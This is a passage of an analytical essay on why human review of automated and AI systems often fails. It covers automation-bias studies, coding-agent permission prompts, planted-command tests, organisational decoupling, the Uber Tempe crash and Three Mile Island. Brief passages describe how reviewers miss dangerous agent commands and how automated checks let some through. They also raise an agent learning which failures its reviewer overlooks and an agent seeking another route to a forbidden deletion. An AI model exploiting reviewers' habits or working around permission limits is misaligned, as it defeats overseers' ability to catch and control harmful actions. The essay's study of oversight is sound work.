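On six occasions the computer failed to announce an event. Students without a computer responded to 97 per cent of these events because they were reading the gauges. Those with a computer responded to 59 per cent. Skitka and colleagues called the misses errors of omission. On other occasions the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, an error of commission.

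The students weren't pilots, but Mosier, Skitka and others had already found similar errors among professional pilots. The difference between 97 and 59 per cent is a particular problem for anyone who adds software as a second check. The students had the same gauges with or without the computer, but they apparently took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong.

### Doctors and an AI that got worse

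One popular remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the computer's, which should stop them from simply adopting it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI. The researchers had told them it was 96 per cent accurate.

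In fact the researchers had chosen the advice themselves. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, half of the third block and none of the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. Half the participants saw the advice before answering. The other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice.

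Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Answering first didn't help, and in the last block the group that did so scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the group that didn't.

There were only two possible answers and the advice in the last block was always wrong, so every correct answer in that block meant that a participant had rejected the advice. The figure of 58 per cent therefore shows that participants rejected bad advice more often than not, which is a partial success. But the group that had answered first scored 52 per cent, which is close to chance.

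That group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the mismatched pictures can't easily explain its decline. Some participants must have classified a heart sound correctly and then changed their answer because the advice disagreed. Their confidence in their initial answers fell over the session, although their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale of 1 to 5, while the advice went from nearly always right to always wrong. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable.

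The trial was small, and participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. Real systems also rarely collapse within 40 cases. A slower decline might give doctors more time to notice, or it might be harder to see.

Participants also did worse than the AI when it was working well. In the first block they scored 81 per cent, but they would have scored 90 per cent by accepting all of the AI's output.

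### When a person improves the result

The same thing happens in many other experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared results using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

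People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The pair beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both:

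| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems the researchers examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human review. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI has got it wrong. Someone who can barely spot fake reviews has little basis for deciding when to overrule a program that usually spots them.

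Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so some entries may be wrong, but the pattern matches the one found in 2024, and the two sets of studies are almost entirely different.

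These averages undermine the common assumption that adding a human reviewer can only make a system safer. They don't show that review is useless, because they count every mistake equally, whereas an organisation may want a reviewer mainly to prevent a few disasters and accept some extra small mistakes in return.

### How overriding teaches reviewers to stop

A reviewer can catch real errors and still make the overall result worse. Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer catches 3 of the 10 but also rejects 2 per cent of the 990 correct outputs, or about 20. Of the reviewer's 23 or so overrides, 3 are right.

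The reviewer increases the number of mistakes from 10 to 27, of which 7 are missed errors and 20 are correct outputs that the reviewer rejected. The review is worthwhile only if letting an error through does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. That could easily be true when the error is a wrongly refused operation, but the reviewer won't see this in daily work.

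Suppose the outputs are the insurer's refusals. When the clerk wrongly overrides one, the insurer pays a claim it didn't owe, and a supervisor may well ask why. When the clerk misses a wrong refusal, the insurer finds out only if the patient appeals. If 5 per cent of patients appeal, as Cigna expected, the 7 missed errors in each batch of 1,000 lead to about one appeal every three batches. Over those three batches, the clerk could hear of about 60 wrong overrides and one missed error.

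The obvious lesson is to override less. The table shows what happens to the clerk's record as they demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything:

| Errors caught, out of 10 | Correct outputs rejected | Overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 13% | 27 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 29% | 13 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% | 11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 10 |

The closer clerks come to approving everything, the higher their total score. A manager who ranks them by accuracy will put the one who never overrides the software at the top, with 99 per cent. The clerk in the first row scores 97.3 per cent but is the most useful of the four to a patient whose claim the software has wrongly refused. Watchers in vigilance experiments seem to make a similar adjustment, without any supervisor, when they report fewer doubtful signals.

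The same clerk's overrides would be more useful if the software were worse. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, a clerk who caught 30 per cent of the errors and rejected 2 per cent of the correct outputs would make 48 overrides, of which 30 were right. The number of mistakes would fall from 100 to 88. At these rates, the clerk reduces the total only if the software is wrong more than 6.25 per cent of the time. As the software improves below that error rate, a smaller and smaller share of the overrides are right, even if the clerk's ability hasn't changed. That ability may also decline, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

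### Software agents that ask permission

AI agents that write and run code have made this kind of review a routine part of many developers' work. An agent asks the user to approve steps such as deleting a file or downloading a program. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative 10,000 actions by its agent Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user.

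OpenAI now lets a second AI handle these requests, and in this example it refused 7 of the 720. If it judged them correctly, a person in its place would have seen about one bad request in every 100. Double jumps on Mackworth's clock were nearly as common, at one in 150.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic page, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading the requests, because if 99 in 100 were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 per cent of them.

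A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through the most requests may have been the quickest to approve them from the start.

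Anthropic was using the experiment to justify a product, "auto mode", which replaces most permission requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful.

The testers stopped only 6 commands that the automated check let through, so using both kinds of review would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

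Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which covers almost anything a program can do. In the interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one practitioner worried about permissions at first but paid less attention once the requests looked familiar. Another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

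Fewer approvals don't always mean less supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of steps they interrupt rises from about 5 to about 9 per cent. Users seem to be moving from in the loop to on the loop, and some may supervise better that way. But they can interrupt an action only if they notice it in time, and an agent can delete a database before a person finishes reading the command.

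In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The developer Simon Willison agreed that it was better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it let through 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. People who have relied on auto mode will have had less practice at reviewing than those who approved every step, and some will have had none.

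### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think this problem will grow, and summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users start to rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code that passes its tests is correct. Users also lose practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and so lose the ability to spot mistakes.

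The evidence that reviewers lose attention within a single session is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill over months or years. Anthropic's experiment and decades of vigilance research support the first claim. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on users' own reports and on early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study didn't test whether those people had become worse at reviewing.

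More direct evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

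Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to assess, whereas an agent acts and asks the person to authorise each step of a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This reply is weaker for jobs where people can see how their approvals turned out, since they would then learn something from experience.

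Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations will not necessarily fix the problem, because reading an explanation takes the attention that a tired user lacks, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The 2024 meta-analysis gives their argument some support, since it found no significant benefit from explanations. The 2026 update did find that people improved more on their own performance when the AI gave explanations, but this came from an exploratory comparison between studies.

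They also raise the possibility that an agent could learn which failures its user is unlikely to notice and make only those. The agent would then be exploiting the reviewer's habits, a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not face from the equipment they monitored.

### When reviewers catch errors

Some reviewers do much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with what they had heard on the call and with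 the family's records.

People also seem to review a plan more carefully than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it puts to them, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just want something different, but the rejection suggests that somebody read it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers do much of their oversight before the agent starts, when they set limits on it and work out the plan together.

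Reviewers may also do better if they find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study gave people 30 cases in one session and never told them the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions in which people were told. When people got both explanations and correct answers, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate is uncertain enough to include no benefit. When people got only explanations, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

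None of the studies varied the feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, the result is consistent with the override counts. The clerk who hears about 60 bad overrides and one missed error learns from this lopsided feedback to approve everything. A clerk who learned the true outcome of every case could find out which kinds of refusal deserve a second look.

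A person's judgement can also add a great deal if the computer's answer doesn't influence it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining the diagnoses of doctors and AI systems gave better results than either group alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. In this arrangement, neither reviews the other's work. The doctor has to diagnose the whole case independently, so the hospital saves none of the doctor's time.

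## Why organisations settle for nominal review

Most organisations buy software to save staff time, so a review thorough enough to catch errors can undo the reason for the purchase.

### What five minutes costs

Suppose an organisation makes a million decisions a month and a full-time reviewer works 160 hours in that time. If each decision gets five minutes of review, the work takes about 83,000 hours and requires about 520 full-time reviewers. At ten seconds each, it takes about 2,800 hours and requires about 17.

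Suppose also that before the software arrived, staff decided each case from scratch in six minutes, which took 625 people:

| Time per review | Reviewers needed | Saving on the original staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 17 | 97% |
| 1 minute | 104 | 83% |
| 5 minutes | 520 | 17% |

The software costs money too. If each employee costs $5,000 a month, five-minute reviews save about $520,000 a month, and the project loses money if the licence costs more than that. Ten-second reviews save about $3 million a month, and the organisation can still say that a person checks every decision.

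An organisation can end up with nominal review without choosing it. A manager who promises to cut the staff budget by 90 per cent has already limited each review to 36 seconds, perhaps without asking how long a careful check takes. If the number of decisions later doubles, the software can process them without extra staff, but each reviewer has half as long for each case.

Writing about British policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, makes this conflict worse. An officer who gets a possible match from a face-recognition program adds information the program lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in prison that day, rather than repeating its calculation. But when a language model summarises the evidence in a case, it produces the analysis the officer would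 otherwise have written. To find a mistake in it, the officer has to know the right analysis already or work it out. Relins and Birks conclude that the promised automation is "achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed".

How much time a model saves a reviewer depends on the kind of mistake the review must catch. Suppose an officer needs 80 minutes to read a case file and 30 minutes to summarise it. If a model writes the summary as 12 statements with page references, the officer might check them in 12 minutes, a minute each, and save 98 of the 110 minutes. That check would expose an invented fact, but not the omission of a witness who contradicts everyone else, because the officer can discover that only by reading the file. If the officer does read it, the model saves at most the 30 minutes of writing.

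Organisations often compromise by reviewing only high-stakes outputs, but Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can identify these in advance. An incident summary may look like a clerical convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers know how it behaves in particular policing tasks.

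They also expect it to be hard for a force to pull back once it depends on a tool and has publicly promised savings. A British government review estimated that fully digitising public services would save more than £45 billion a year. A department that has to deliver its share of those savings will find it hard to ask for more reviewers.

### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Cost explains why an organisation would skimp on review, but not why it would promise review at all. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan suggested a reason in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt the offices, job titles and procedures that outsiders expect because this earns them legitimacy, which helps them attract money and avoid criticism, whether or not the procedures improve the work. If a procedure gets in the way, the organisation can keep it on paper and do the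 work another way, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

A decoupled organisation avoids inspecting its own work closely, and its members trust one another to do their jobs. It also measures activity instead of results. Meyer and Rowan observed that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, meaning that a hospital can count treatments without checking whether they worked. An insurer does something similar if it reports how many refusals its clerks reviewed but not how many errors they caught. This can happen without anyone lying, because the executives can sincerely believe that the clerks check the software while the clerks believe that somebody tested it before they received it.

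Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how a legal duty can have the same effect. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear how employers had to comply. Many responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and complaints procedures. Edelman argued in 1992 that organisations tend to comply through visible structures like these when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is hard to enforce. She thought the structures could still make a difference, since the people who ran them sometimes pushed for real change.

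In a 2011 study of about a thousand federal court opinions in discrimination cases, Edelman and colleagues found that judges had increasingly accepted over the decades that an employer with such structures was treating people fairly. The judges often did not ask whether the structures worked. By adopting them, employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

Most rules on human review fit Edelman's description, because they require trained and competent reviewers but don't specify how many errors they should catch. But some judges have so far been less trusting than those Edelman studied. The Amsterdam court of appeal wanted proof that Uber's employees had done more than a symbolic review, and the judge in the Cigna case was unimpressed by a doctor who only pushes a button.

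### Telling decoupling from delay

An organisation with an ineffective review may just be late. It takes time to hire reviewers and give them access to files, and on the day the organisation announces its policy, a slow starter looks the same as one that will never start. The two should look different later:

| What to examine | If the organisation is late | If it has decoupled the policy |
|---|---|---|
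| Tests of the review | It plants errors or audits samples, and acts on bad results | It counts completed reviews |
| Time per case | Rises until reviewers can do the job | Stays low, or falls as volume grows |
| Reviewers who slow down | Managers ask what they found | Managers tell them to keep up |
| Response to exposure | The work changes | The wording changes |

Telling them apart therefore takes evidence from at least two dates. The survey of 2,972 companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO doesn't provide this, because it compares companies' published commitments rather than their reviewers' work over time.

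Cigna was adding procedures to PxDx by 2014, and eight years later its doctors were still signing refusals in about a second each. One medical director said her bosses had pressed her to work faster. If the documents and the former employees' accounts are right, they suggest decoupling, although they don't show what Cigna's executives intended.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who catches nothing can still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the technical system, which protects the system and its makers.

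On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the journey and looked up only about a second before the impact.

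The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Once the software detected an emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless braking. It alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

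Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn, when it cut the number to one. Its managers rarely looked at the recordings that would have shown what the operators were doing. The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak safety assessments, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency.

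In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Criminal liability therefore fell entirely on the person nearest to the crash, as Elish's account would predict. The account's claim that this person has limited control fits less well, because Vasquez had a working brake and steering wheel, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Vasquez had no control over how the software treated pedestrians or how many people Uber put in the car, and so could be at fault and still have taken too much of the blame. Uber was not held criminally liable, but it reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and the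 NTSB strongly criticised it in public.

The same incentive exists in an insurance office. If a missed error counts against the clerk who signed the refusal, the insurer has less to lose from giving clerks too little time to check. Sterz and colleagues would not hold a clerk morally responsible for a mistake the clerk could not have seen, but a disciplinary panel might, because the clerk signed the form.

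### Who supplies the human?

A software vendor and its customer can also each treat human review as the other's responsibility. The vendor can advertise a human in the loop because its software waits for someone to click "approve", but leave the customer to find that person. The customer may have bought the software because the vendor's estimate of the savings assumed 17 reviewers rather than 520. If something goes wrong, the vendor can say that it provided an approval step, and the customer can say that it bought a product with human review built in.

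Reviewers also depend on the vendor for information. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June 2026 discussion among members of a British consortium on AI in finance, most of them from banks, insurers and technology firms, about how little some outside suppliers disclose about their models. The members also noted that the models within a system can change independently of one another. A reviewer who has learned to spot one version's mistakes may look for the wrong ones after an update.

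The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for finance, addressed this split in draft guidance that month. It suggested that before buying an AI system, a bank should consider how well the design lets its staff oversee the system and find out whether the vendor will do any of the oversight, for instance when it releases a new version. A bank that asks these questions before signing can budget for reviewers, whereas one that asks later may have already spent the money.

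### When a review rule protects a flawed system

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks a rule requiring human review can do harm even if everyone follows it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input.

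Green argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. Yet the policies still make algorithms look safe, Green argues, so an agency that would otherwise have to fix a faulty algorithm, or do without it, can adopt it and point to the official who has the last word. Green wrote that such policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

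An American court case shows how a human decision-maker can make an algorithm more acceptable. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the Wisconsin judge had used COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its maker kept the formula secret, so Loomis couldn't dispute how it had produced his score. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using the scores, as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the judge received written warnings about the program's limits. The court relied on judges to give the score its proper weight, although they couldn't see the formula either.

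Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. The argument would therefore take place while the agency can still give up the project without losing much.

The first step of Green's argument has exceptions, such as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who often noticed wrong risk scores. The second step is harder to prove because it depends on what agencies would have done without the policy. Australia's government built Robodebt without promising that an official would review each debt, so at least one government adopted a harmful system without that reassurance. But in the Loomis case, the court allowed risk scores partly because the judge had discretion.

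Wilson and colleagues focus more on language. They define humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, as using the phrase "human in the loop" to present a system in the best light without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They partly blame the word "loop". If a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information and normally don't have to do anything, but in an engineer's control loop, the person's response goes back to the machine and changes what it does. A company can therefore just keep a person informed while its customers imagine that the person's response changes what the system does.

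The law can encourage such wording. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues point out that this gave companies a reason to claim a human in the loop without explaining what the person did. The GDPR's exemption for decisions that are not "solely automated" can have a similar effect.

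Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person takes part in training the system or in its decisions, what effect the person has, and what evidence there is of that effect. If someone takes part in decisions with no evident effect, they consider the claim that a human is in the loop likely to be humanwashing. These are good questions for a buyer to ask a vendor, but a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has measured the effect. Wilson and colleagues don't estimate how common humanwashing is. They propose to survey and observe people who review AI decisions to learn, among other things, how often reviewers override the AI.

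### When skipping review is reasonable

An organisation may have good reasons to leave some decisions to software. A bank has to accept or block a card payment while the customer waits at the till, so a five-minute review would come too late. Reviewers also make mistakes, and in the pooled experiments, people working with an AI that was better than them did worse than the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues, who favour human oversight, accept that it can introduce errors and biases and may not be humanly possible in some situations.

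They also describe systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it, instead of checking single outputs as they appear. The 17 reviewers who can give each of a million decisions ten seconds could instead give about 33,000 of them five minutes each. If 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong, a random sample of that size would contain about 330 of the month's 10,000 errors. Suppose the reviewers find 200 of these and trace half of them to a single fault, such as a form that the software misreads. If that fault also causes half of all the errors, repairing it would prevent about 5,000 a month. Ten-second reviews would have to catch half of all errors to prevent as many.

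Sampling doesn't help most of the people whose cases the software got wrong before it was repaired, so they still need a way to appeal. It also works badly for rare disasters, because a sample may never include one. An organisation that doesn't bear the consequences of its errors will also tend to conclude that many decisions don't need a reviewer.

Even when an organisation has good reason to skip review, it is better to skip it openly. The organisation can then publish the software's error rate and let people judge whether that rate is acceptable. It gains little by keeping 17 people to click "approve" on everything, and doing so lets managers and customers assume that somebody is checking.

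### The doubts of 2026

In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had questioned the use of human-in-the-loop review. Regulators warned that human oversight of individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted financial firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would if it didn't involve AI.

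Firms had already raised similar doubts at three roundtables the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants thought that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems could do (Bank of England, 2026). According to the Bank's minutes for February 2026, members of the AI consortium expected keeping a human in the loop to become "increasingly strained" as firms adopted agents. In June they suggested more use of wargaming, in which a firm simulates failures to see how its systems respond. These were not the Bank's own views, and many of the people who held them worked for firms that would have to pay for the reviewers.

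Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, made a similar argument from psychology. Brandwine compared people who approve an agent's actions with emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm at first but slow down after weeks of false ones. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Brandwine expects a reviewer to do a good job at first, then "an okay job", and soon a poor one. This is consistent with Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, although Brandwine gave no figures.

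Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Brandwine acknowledged that an agent without permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it. He said that telling the agent why the action would cause harm worked much better.

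Under this scheme, an employee whose agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage is responsible for it. That could create a new moral crumple zone, since the employee may never have seen the script. Whether it does depends on how much the employee could control beforehand. An employee who chose the agent's task and permissions had a real chance to prevent the damage, unlike one whose manager told them to use an agent that another team had set up.

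Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, pointed out that Amazon has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells services for running AI agents, and customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each step. Hembree still thought Brandwine was right about people's attention. The Next Web reported related views from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and IBM warned that putting humans in the loop amounted to "liability laundering". All these companies sell AI, so their agreement adds less support than it would if they had nothing to gain.

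Making a senior person responsible for the whole process has a clear advantage over blaming a clerk, because the senior person can hire more reviewers or withdraw the software. Britain already holds senior managers in finance personally accountable for the areas they run. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that these rules fully cover AI tools that replace human decisions rather than assist them. Accountability also takes effect mostly after the harm. It may persuade a manager to build a better system, but it doesn't stop a particular wrong refusal from going out.

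The FSB combined the two approaches in its June draft. It wanted reviewers to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggested that firms reward them for the quality of their decisions. It also told firms to investigate reviewers who always approve what an agent recommends. For some agents, it accepted that another AI might have to do the monitoring, while people remained ultimately accountable.

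Some respondents thought the draft was too weak. MSP Advisory, a consultancy, complained that wherever the FSB found a traditional control no longer worked, it relaxed the control instead of redesigning it. The firm wanted any AI that oversees another AI to be designed so that the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. Ramasamy, who replied as an individual, wanted the FSB to require that reviewers can realistically intervene, given their time and caseload. Without this, Ramasamy warned, a human in the loop could become a "compliance artifact". Ramasamy also proposed technical limits on what an AI system may do on its own.

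In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB asked for more human involvement than it had in the draft. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents "do not reason like humans".

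Triggers make careful review practical if they select few enough cases. If a trigger sends one decision in 30 to a person, the same 17 reviewers can spend five minutes on each case they receive. But a firm that sets its triggers by the amount of money at stake could miss a cheap blood test that matters a great deal to the patient. The FSB's June draft suggested that a person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, and gave the approval of a health insurance claim as its example. An insurer that did this for a million claims a month, at five minutes each, would need all 520 reviewers.

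## How some fields made human review work

An organisation has more reason to pay for careful human control when it bears the cost of a failure. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was expected to cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owners could repair the reactor, and it never ran again. Afterwards, the American nuclear industry rebuilt much of the human side of its work. Airlines, airports and breast-screening clinics have also developed forms of human control that are tested.

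### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a fault cut off the water supply to the steam generators of a reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to release the rising pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. No instrument measured whether water covered the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the operators judged this from the high water level in a connected tank, the pressuriser.

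Meanwhile, an emergency system had automatically started pumping in water. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The water level fell below the top of the core, which overheated and partly melted. The commission concluded that if the operators had not reduced the flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power without epistemic access, because they could override the emergency system but did not know that it was responding correctly.

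The control room made diagnosis harder. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Some indicators they needed were on the back of the panel. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, so one more would have been hard to notice.

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, another at a federal utility and an NRC official pointed out the risk before 1979, but nobody warned the other plants. A Three Mile Island operator had also complained about the control room in 1978, and the plant's utility did nothing.

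The reforms dealt with several of these failures:

- Control rooms: the NRC required plants to review the design of their control rooms and install a console displaying the main safety readings.
- Simulators: the NRC wanted realistic practice with several failures at once, so that operators would get better at working out what was wrong.
- Licensing: from May 1980, the top management of a plant's owner had to certify each applicant for an operator's licence, according to the NRC. Licensed operators now also take a practical test every year.
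- Inspection: at least two NRC inspectors work full time at each plant.
- Shared experience: the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which passes on lessons from one plant to the others.

Bainbridge recommended similar measures for operators in 1983, including simulator practice and better alarms.

The NRC says the changes after the accident significantly improved safety, and no American power reactor has melted down since. But the NRC is judging its own reforms. It also required better valves, piping and automatic shutdown systems, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the operators. Resident inspectors can also miss problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to a thin inner lining.

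### Cockpits and the 737 MAX

Airlines had learned the danger of not sharing warnings a few years earlier. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground, but United had warned only its own pilots.

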